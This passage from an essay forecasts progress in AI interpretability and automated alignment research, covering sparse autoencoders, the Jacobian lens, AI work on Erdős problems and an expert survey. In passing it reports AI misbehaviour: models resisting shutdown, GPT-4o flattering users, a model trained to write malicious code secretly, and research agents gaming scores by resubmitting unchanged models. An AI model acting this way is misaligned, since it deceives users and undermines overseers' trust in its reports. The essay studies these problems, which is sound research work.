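1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activity x at one layer.
2. Train a second, much wider network to turn x into a long list of numbers f, in which nearly every entry is zero.
3. Have this second network rebuild x from f, by adding up one fixed direction for each non-zero entry.
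4. Adjust the second network to reduce

   (error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f).

5. Read the texts that most strongly activate each entry, and give it a name.

The constant λ sets how heavily training penalises extra entries. Without this penalty, the network could rebuild x from hundreds of entries that mean nothing on their own. The penalty often makes using one entry for each concept the solution with the lowest training loss. Researchers usually call the entries latents or features, and often have another AI system name each one.

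In early work, researchers at Anthropic found features for subtle ideas, such as hedging or hesitating, and for music that expresses discontent. They could also change a model's behaviour by adjusting a feature. When they turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Many researchers hoped for more than this. If the features were the concepts the model really uses, people could use a complete list of them to check whether a model was using the concept of deception.

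But the penalty can also distort the features. If one feature means "starts with E" and another means "elephant", the word "elephant" should activate both, which adds two units of penalty. Training can remove one unit by making the elephant feature represent both meanings, which leaves the other feature with the odd meaning "starts with E but isn't elephant". Researchers call this feature absorption. They also found that small autoencoders miss concepts, while larger ones split concepts into ever finer pieces, with no obvious size at which to stop.

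### The negative results of 2025

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the results of testing whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task. They reasoned that a tool good enough for ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, should already let people do something new, or at least compete with simpler methods.

The task was to detect harmful requests from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a model with published parameters. The simple method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, then adds up the results. The team compared it with probes limited to one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder.

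The researchers expected the feature-based probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should have less opportunity than a linear probe to pick up accidental differences between the two sets of examples. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources. Some test requests used tricks that had not appeared in training to get past a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

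The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar requests, with a 0.999 chance of rating a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Probes with a single feature couldn't fit the training examples well. Probes with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but were clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to do better. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

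The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity. This lowered the score by less than 0.001 on the training examples but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder was discarding information that mattered most in new situations.

The features also helped the team find flaws in the data. One of the features that best separated the original examples represented question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this flaw and others like it, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could reveal such flaws about as well. They also tested probes on many more datasets, and the feature-based ones did worse on average than a standard statistical baseline.

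Smith and colleagues put basic research on sparse autoencoders aside for the time being because of their own experiment and other groups' disappointing results. They thought their experiment alone was not enough to justify the change. They considered a breakthrough from the method unlikely in the near future and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

The experiment doesn't show exactly what went wrong. The autoencoders may have failed to learn the right concepts, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. One commenter thought there had never been much reason to expect interpretability to help with this task. The task also suited the linear probe, because the team already knew what it wanted to detect and had labelled examples. Researchers can't train a probe for a problem they haven't thought of, and the main remaining argument for sparse autoencoders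 is that they might help find such problems. In a staged audit at Anthropic, the teams that found a model's secret objective used sparse autoencoders.

The episode also shows how a trend can mislead a forecaster. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion to the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, notes that newer autoencoders rebuilt a model's activity more accurately with the same number of features, but warns that this accuracy may be a poor guide to usefulness. Anyone who had extrapolated the falling error would have been right that it would keep falling, but could have been wrong to infer that autoencoders were becoming more useful.

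### Amodei's two dates

A month after the DeepMind results, Amodei published the best-known dated forecast in the field. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035) interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", meaning a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

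The earlier date is a company's own target, and the later one is a prediction. They are hard to reconcile unless the target is much easier to reach, because a tool that could reliably detect most problems in 2027 would already do much of what he expects of the MRI at least three years later.

Amodei based his optimism on recent results. Researchers could now follow some of a model's intermediate steps, such as from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. He noted that a year earlier they could neither do this nor identify millions of concepts in a model. But one good year is weak evidence of the field's average pace, because superposition had held back progress in the previous years. Amodei was also trying to recruit researchers and persuade other companies to invest more, so he had reasons to sound hopeful.

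He was less hopeful that the work would finish in time. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, the MRI could arrive years after the systems it is most needed for.

### Competing views of the field

In his June 2025 account of the field, Sharkey divides its history into waves. In the early wave, up to about 2021, researchers set out to show that neural networks contain any structure people can understand. They succeeded, but then couldn't explain the mixed neurons. The next wave began in 2022 with the study of superposition and soon came to rely on sparse autoencoders. Sharkey thinks this wave entered a crisis in 2025, and that the DeepMind results were the last of the setbacks that caused it.

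He tentatively suggests that a new wave could grow out of parameter decomposition. Sparse autoencoders split up a network's activity, which changes with every input, while parameter decomposition splits up its parameters, the numbers set during training. The pieces must add up to exactly the original network, so no part of it can be left out. Each piece should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. If one piece stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing it should change nothing when the model answers a question about chess. But the existing methods were not yet robust or scalable enough to prove their worth.

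If Sharkey is right, progress within a wave should be easier to forecast than the arrival of the next one. A single past interval is too little evidence to predict when the next wave will start. About four years passed between Olah's warning in 2018 that mixed neurons were a serious obstacle and the start of the wave that followed. The same delay after 2025 would put a new wave in 2029.

The crisis did not surprise everyone. Tan's *mech interp lacks good paradigms* appeared eight months before the DeepMind results. Others doubt that there was a crisis. *Methodological disaster zone*, by Potts, compares interpretability with post-training, which refines models after their initial training. Post-training researchers also faced reports that supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data, but they carried on and made progress. If Potts is right, the talk of crisis partly reflects how interpretability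 researchers see themselves.

Neel Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and took part in its work on sparse autoencoders. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he no longer saw a realistic path to understanding models deeply and reliably before companies deploy human-level systems. He had once thought interpretability had a small chance of enormous success, but he now thought it had a high probability of moderate success.

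He argues that large models are messy, and that even someone who understands 90% of a model can't rule out that the deception is in the other 10%. Researchers also often misread their own results. In one well-known experiment, they appeared to change a model's knowledge so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gave directions there. Later work suggested that they had only added a much stronger signal that overrode the old fact. The edited model would also say that Barack Obama was born in Rome if the prompt mentioned the tower first.

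Wiblin summarises Nanda's hope as a tool that picks up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. Suppose this means that the tool can detect 90% of concepts, and that each check has a 90% chance of detecting any one of them. Its chance of catching a particular deceptive thought is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, with one check and 89% with two. More checks can't raise the chance above 90%, because the tool can't detect the remaining 10% of concepts. A second, unrelated safeguard that catches 70% of cases would reduce the misses from 10% to 3%. This is why Nanda wants developers to combine several imperfect methods. He doesn't expect any method, including those outside interpretability, to prove that a model is safe.

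He also favours simple tools. When another group reported that models resisted being shut down, a colleague of his read the models' written reasoning and found, without needing to look inside the network, that they were trying to finish their assigned problems. The resistance disappeared once the instructions said that allowing the shutdown was more important.

Eric Ho of Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, makes the most optimistic case in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. He argues that the field has barely started, and guesses that it had fewer than 150 full-time researchers worldwide. Computer vision and language processing also looked like academic curiosities until people scaled them up, and then they advanced within a few years. Interpretability could scale in the same way, because AI agents can already do some of the tedious work of sorting and labelling a model's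 parts.

Ho also thinks that models are simpler inside than they look. Goodfire's researchers recovered species' positions on the tree of life from the internal activity of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and another group found that language models arrange numbers along a spiral and add them by rotation. These examples show that training often produces orderly structure, but researchers reported them because they were orderly, so they don't show how much of a typical model is like this. The comparison with computer vision has a similar weakness, because people remember the fields that took off. Ho gives no timetable and accepts that success is not guaranteed.

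Potts responded to a wider range of doubts in August 2025. Some critics think interpretability produces only analysis and never improves a model. Potts replied that researchers used a method for visualising networks to build a leading image classifier as early as 2013, and that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for some language models. Others cite the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight. Potts replied that insight can also show which simple method will scale. For example, researchers studying how models keep track of word order found methods that helped make very long inputs possible.

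Potts conceded the most on safety. In 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it flatter users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause inside the network. Potts still had no clear case in which interpretability had made AI safer. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when those tests start to fail.

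Potts and Nanda agree more than their tone suggests, since both expect other methods to contribute the most for now and want interpretability research to continue. Ho and Nanda disagree about how far the field can get in the time available, and no result from 2025 could settle that disagreement.

### The Jacobian lens

The best evidence so far about who was right comes from Gurnee et al.'s July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words a model's internal activity disposes it to produce, now or later. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

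A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, and keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text. Its layers update this list in turn, and it predicts the next token from the final version. Gurnee and colleagues asked how a small change to the list at an intermediate layer would alter the final list, at the same position or any later one. In symbols, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

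where h is the list at the intermediate layer and h_final the list at the end. They averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts. The averaging matters because in any single text a concept may affect the output for reasons peculiar to that text. Multiplying h by J, and then applying the model's usual final step, gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The top few words describe what the activity is about.

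In one test, they told the model to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. At successive layers, the lens showed words about arithmetic, then "nine", then "seven", although none of these appeared in the output.

They gave the name J-space to the part of the activity that the lens can describe with a few words. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activity but seems to matter far more than its size suggests. To show this, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then altered its internal activity to swap that choice for another. They split their representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of it, and the part outside, then scaled both to equal strength. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials,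 compared with 5% for the outside part. The 5% fell to zero when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then said the passage was in French and named the franc as the currency, but continued the text in Spanish. According to Anthropic's summary, when the researchers kept the model from using the J-space at all, it still chatted normally but lost its more advanced abilities, such as multi-step reasoning.

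The lens has also revealed things relevant to safety. It sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" when a model was being tested, and removing these concepts could bring out hidden bad behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These results are closer to the success story Potts wanted than anything he could point to in 2025, though researchers had built the malicious model for the purpose.

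Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement. This resembles the tree's goal of controlling what goes on inside a model through training. But they trained on the model's words, not the lens's output, so we can't tell whether the lens would still be accurate if developers trained a model to produce good lens output.

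Much of the evidence comes from a company studying its own models. Nanda provided an independent check in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of responses by outside experts. His team reproduced the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with published parameters. He found the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, but was not convinced of all the details. The lens also worked well with only ten short texts, so it needs far less storage and computing power than sparse autoencoders, which for one family of models had taken his team 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3.

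Nanda's assessment of the lens's practical value fits his forecast from the year before. He expects the lens to suggest explanations an investigator hadn't considered, but also to miss important things and raise many false alarms. It can describe only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers.

He added that basically no existing interpretability technique could reliably flag everything important in a model. That is a higher standard than Amodei's "most model problems", but it suggests that the 2027 goal was still some way off in mid-2026. The AuditBench results suggest the same, since the investigator succeeded in only 58% of runs even with the best tool. That rate could count as "most" problems, but it isn't reliable detection, and it isn't a success for interpretability because the tool didn't look inside the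 model.

If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic has less than three months left and will almost certainly miss the goal. If it means by the end of that year, Anthropic has nearly fifteen months, and help from AI systems could speed up the research. But nobody has said which problems count or how often a tool must find them, so in December 2027 Anthropic and its critics could disagree about whether the same results meet the goal.

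### Scorecard

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many researchers, as Olah recalls: nobody will really understand vision models | 2013 | Too pessimistic about parts of these models |
| Hubinger: explaining parts will come before checking whole models | 2022 | Right so far |
| Hubinger: scale is the main obstacle to explaining most parts | 2022 | Probably wrong |
| Smith and colleagues: probes built from features will do better on unfamiliar requests | Before their results of March 2025 | Wrong on the task they tested |
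| Smith and colleagues: sparse autoencoders will not transform the field soon | March 2025 | Right so far |
| Amodei: reliable detection of most model problems by 2027 (a goal) | April 2025 | Not yet met |
| Amodei: an "MRI for AI" between 2030 and 2035 | April 2025 | Too early to judge |
| Sharkey: a new wave may be close | June 2025 | Unclear |
| Nanda: useful partial tools, but no full understanding in time | July 2025 | Right so far |

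Forecasts about the order of progress or about partial success have been the most accurate. They are also the easiest to get right, because most fields solve some easy problems before the hard ones, and "moderately useful" covers a wide range of outcomes. Forecasts that relied on a particular method have been less accurate. Sparse autoencoders disappointed many of their backers, and none of the forecasts in the table predicted the Jacobian lens, which improves on an older, simpler tool.

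Smith and colleagues tested a hypothesis that turned out to be wrong, but it was the most useful forecast in the table for planning research. It specified a task, a rival method and a result that would count against it, so the team could act on the answer within months. None of the other forecasts had a numerical probability or an agreed rule for settling it.

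## Research done by AI systems and which work it speeds up

Forecasters who rely on the history of other fields assume that people do the research. AI systems now do some of it, and they speed up some kinds of work more than others. They improve fastest at tasks whose results people or computers can check easily, so automation may change the order in which fields advance.

When answers take little work to check, developers can train a system by rewarding it for every answer that passes, and users can run the trained system many times and keep only what passes. Suppose a system gets a hard problem right in 1% of attempts. With a perfect check, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer, and 500 give over 99%. If the check also lets through 5% of wrong answers, about 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones will pass out of 10,000 attempts, so only about one accepted answer in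 six is correct. Running more attempts doesn't improve that share.

AI can change which of two fields finishes first. In an invented example, field C needs 20 years of human work, 90% of it easy to check, and field D needs 10 years, 20% of it easy to check. Without AI, D finishes ten years earlier. If AI makes the easy-to-check work ten times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, C takes 3.8 years and D takes 8.2, so C finishes first.

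### Empirical and conceptual alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some work is judged only by whether it improves a number, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science (a looser use of the phrase than Kuhn's), people also have to decide whether an experiment was informative and what it means, but they can keep correcting their judgments with new data or formal proofs. In conceptual research, people have no such data or proofs and can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

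Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on what checks are available, not how much thought the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Alignment research includes work to improve a number, normal science, and conceptual work. Researchers work on a number when they try to lower a model's rate of sycophancy. They do normal science when they train a model to write insecure code and study why it then misbehaves in unrelated ways. Conceptual work includes formal definitions of agency, early proposals for debate between AI systems, and overall arguments that a system is safe. Work can also change category, as theories about deceptive models did when models became capable enough for researchers to test some of them.

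Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate empirical alignment research about as well as physics or biology, where experts have a good record of reaching agreement. Experiments on AI models also run at computer speed. He is more worried about conceptual work, because philosophers disagree persistently and alignment researchers disagree about which of their existing work is good.

People who can't judge a piece of work directly can still judge the process that produced it. A reader who doesn't understand a string theory textbook can ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. This is harder with an AI system, because we usually have less evidence that it is trying to get things right than we have for a human colleague. Even a system with no plan to sabotage the research might agree with its evaluators to please them or find a way to cheat on the test.

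In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a commenter objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. If so, AI systems that are weak at judging arguments would slow empirical research too. Carlsmith agreed with another commenter that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

### Mathematics as the clearest case

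Computers can check mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. A small trusted program verifies that every step follows from the ones before it, so nobody has to judge whether the argument is convincing.

Much of the evidence about AI in mathematics comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture in 2026.

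At first, AI systems mostly found solutions that people had already published. Scientific American reports that two mathematicians used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to ten Erdős problems. It later counted about 100 problems that AI tools had helped mark as solved since October 2025, mostly through literature search. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* counts four new solutions and nine already in the literature, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five and eight. On either count, roughly two-thirds of the successes came from literature search. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the team concluded that many problems were "open" because the relevant papers were obscure, not because the problems were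 hard.

People often learned that an Erdős problem had already been solved only after announcing an AI system's solution. On 25 December 2025, the student Kevin Barreto posted what he believed was the first Erdős problem that an AI system had solved alone. Within hours, someone else found that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January, Barreto and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and another AI system, Aristotle, had produced a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem alone, because nobody had found an earlier solution.

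By mid-2026, literature search made up a smaller share. *From Solvers to Research* reports counts from a community register of AI work on Erdős problems:

| Kind of work | Cases |
|---|---|
| Collaboration with significant human involvement | 116 |
| Literature search | 77 |
| Mostly AI, no comparable literature found | 57 |
| Mostly AI, building on known literature | 37 |
| Mostly AI, comparable literature found afterwards | 24 |

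Literature search accounts for about a quarter of the cases in the register, assuming no case appears twice. The register covers many kinds of activity, so a case is not necessarily a solved problem.

Some of the new results are important. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Fields medalist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a top mathematics journal without hesitation.

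### Successes without a denominator

A list of solved problems shows little about how often AI systems succeed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) recounts the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and how much people helped. A few tests do give the number of problems attempted.

| Test | Problems attempted | New results |
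|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 or 5 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 |
| *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 68 | 2 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results claimed |

The success rates range from under 1% to about 9%, but we can't treat them as a trend because the problems differ so much in difficulty. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine results from May covered seven problems, only four of which were clearly resolved.

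Their own test is the best controlled. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, based on their interest and apparent difficulty. Each of five AI models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. An attempt succeeded only if an independent checker accepted a Lean proof or disproof of the conjecture. Astra settled two conjectures, and none of the other models settled any. Further attempts with varying budgets brought Astra's total to five, including Problem 1.

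Checking a result takes longer when it has no formal proof. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu and his collaborators also built an AI proof checker, which found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had missed in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. He presents these as selected cases, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

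Someone must still confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof means what mathematicians think it means. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and other researchers disputed whether its formal statement matched the informal one. Liu also lists a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced in November 2026 and reportedly about 17 million lines of Lean long. Nobody will read that much code, so mathematicians' confidence in the claim will have to depend on the checking program and the comparatively short statement of the theorem.

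### What happens to human base rates

Base rates from human mathematicians now look far too low for problems like these. AI Impacts found a 117-year half-life for conjectures, which implies that people would resolve about 0.4 of 68 open conjectures in a year. Astra resolved five within about two months, which would take people roughly 12 years at that rate. The comparison is rough because the half-life comes from a different list. But easier problems probably don't explain the gap, since Bloom chose hard ones, many of which mathematicians had studied for decades.

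A forecaster also can't simply adopt a new rate of five every two months. Astra solved Problem 74 in all six of its attempts, but solved none of 56 other conjectures in 172 attempts. It solved a few in only some of its attempts, such as Problem 548, which it solved once in three. Most of the 68 seem to be either easy for this model or far too hard for it. If that holds for other models, progress will come in batches when companies release better ones, as in the invented field B.

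The original run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two conjectures, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five. That is a little under one extra solution for each doubling of spending, which is consistent with Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns, though five solutions are too few to test it.

The literature searches also show that some problems listed as open had been solved decades ago, so human mathematicians were slightly faster than the old base rates suggested. This error probably matters less for famous conjectures, whose solutions rarely go unnoticed.

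Proving statements is only part of mathematical research. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the right lemmas much harder than proving them. An automated prover would therefore help less in agent foundations, where researchers are often unsure whether they have the right definitions.

### Alignment research with a score to improve

Researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested AI systems on alignment problems that already have benchmarks (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to find a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier papers, proposed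 methods, shared results and tried again. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

A method's score on each benchmark was how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 60%, 60% and 0% of the gaps would score zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 40%. Methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities failed, and the agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

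The best-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods that the agents developed with only one benchmark, instead of several, did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the human idea. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

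The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods each received one noisy score, the highest would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the methods' true quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. The gains on the unseen benchmark are better evidence that the methods work, because nobody used it to pick the top-scoring method.

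In a test closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit covered only the behaviours Sonnet was trying to fix, so it doesn't show that the two models were similarly safe overall.

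A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model because noise might raise its score.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions that had no score to improve. The Princeton-led team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect changes in data that make a model unreliable. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus separate computing power for experiments. They succeeded if an author of the original paper judged theirs good enough for the conference.

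Those authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, fixed broken equipment and run hundreds of experiments without human help. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, then wrote up negative results. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in similar ways.

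Before the runs, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents were better at engineering than predicted and didn't get stuck.

Two papers are a small sample, and only the one on personas is close to alignment. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

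The same model, Opus 4.8, did well in Anthropic's study and badly in the NeurIPS one, which fits the idea that agents do better when their work is easy to check. But the studies differed in other ways. Anthropic's agents could test a method in half an hour and start again, while the NeurIPS agents had to manage one long project. We can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the lack of a score.

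### Crowding out, and help with judging arguments

If AI systems produce measurable improvements every few hours, companies may put their money and staff into that work and neglect work that is harder to score. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent has no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. In 48 hours, an agent could complete at most 96 half-hour training runs, but it couldn't finish a single test for a failure that appears only after three days of work. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

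Mathematicians have already changed what they work on. Noga Alon, who had solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because AI could. Neglected work could benefit if people move to questions that AI handles badly. But Bloom described a growing number of papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Checking them would take time that people could spend on other work.

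A more serious danger is that people accept bad work without noticing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from sabotage and from failing to find a solution. Developers who fail to find a solution at least know they don't have one, but if neither people nor AI systems spot an error in an argument for safety, developers may confidently release a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors because much alignment research consists of tasks without clear criteria, where human judgement is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers won't help if they all make the same mistake.

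Carlsmith replies that automated empirical research could help people judge arguments better. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical papers and test whether readers find more of them with an AI assistant. They could test debate between AI systems on questions with known answers. They could also ask a model to forecast events that happened after its training data ended. AI systems could design and run thousands of these experiments, and people could then use the most successful methods to work on conceptual questions.

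Early evidence on AI reviewers is mixed. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but listed the fatal ones among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether the reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. Liu reports a more encouraging case, in which his group's checker found an error that three other AI systems had missed over twelve rounds of reviewing a number theory paper.

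Mathematicians could confirm that error once the checker had pointed it out, but there is no similar way to confirm that a definition of agency captures what matters in real AI systems. Anyone who trusted an AI judge on that question would be relying on its record with questions whose answers people already knew.

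## Which branches of alignment research are likely to advance first

A forecaster who wants to rank the branches of alignment research can start by asking the people who work in them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical AI safety and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them did so. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

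- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average importance by the average tractability to get a "promise" score out of 25. These are the five highest-scoring areas, the three lowest, and four in between:

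| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
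| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 59 | Theory of agents that are part of their world | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| 60 | Finding features and circuits in networks | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |
| 74 | Why oversized networks still generalise | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
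| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | Geometry of the training problem | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

The list ranks only 76 areas because 29 others received too few ratings, including every area in fairness, ethics and privacy. The ranked areas had between 3 and 16 raters each, so one more rating could change the order. If a fourth rater had given the top area a 3 for importance, its promise score would have dropped to 19.13 and it would have ranked joint fourth.

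### Tractability by branch

Tractability is a better basis than promise for forecasting which branch will advance first, because an unimportant problem can still be easy. The averages below depend on a judgement about which of the survey's areas belong to each of the six branches. The survey's category of theory and provable safety stands in for agent foundations.

| Branch | Areas | Average importance | Average tractability | Raters per area |
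|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 7 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3–16 |
| Interpretability | 7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 6–8 |
| Training-based alignment | 7 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4–5 |
| Robustness | 3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Scalable oversight | 5 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 8–10 |
| Agent foundations and related theory | 6 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 10–12 |

Evaluations are clearly ahead, but the other five branches are within half a point of one another, too close to rank with any confidence. The six people who rated the tractability of finding features and circuits disagreed so much that their average rating of 3.17 has a standard error of about 0.6. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden or unmeasured abilities, and their average of 4.25 has a standard error of only about 0.1.

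The wording of the question also favours evaluations, because it specifies "measurable" advances. Evaluators produce measurements as part of their work, but a theorist could make a great advance that nobody can measure. Recruitment may have raised scores too, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written well-known papers in each area, and they may be optimistic about their own work. This wouldn't change the ranking if every group were equally optimistic, but nobody has checked whether theorists are as optimistic as evaluators.

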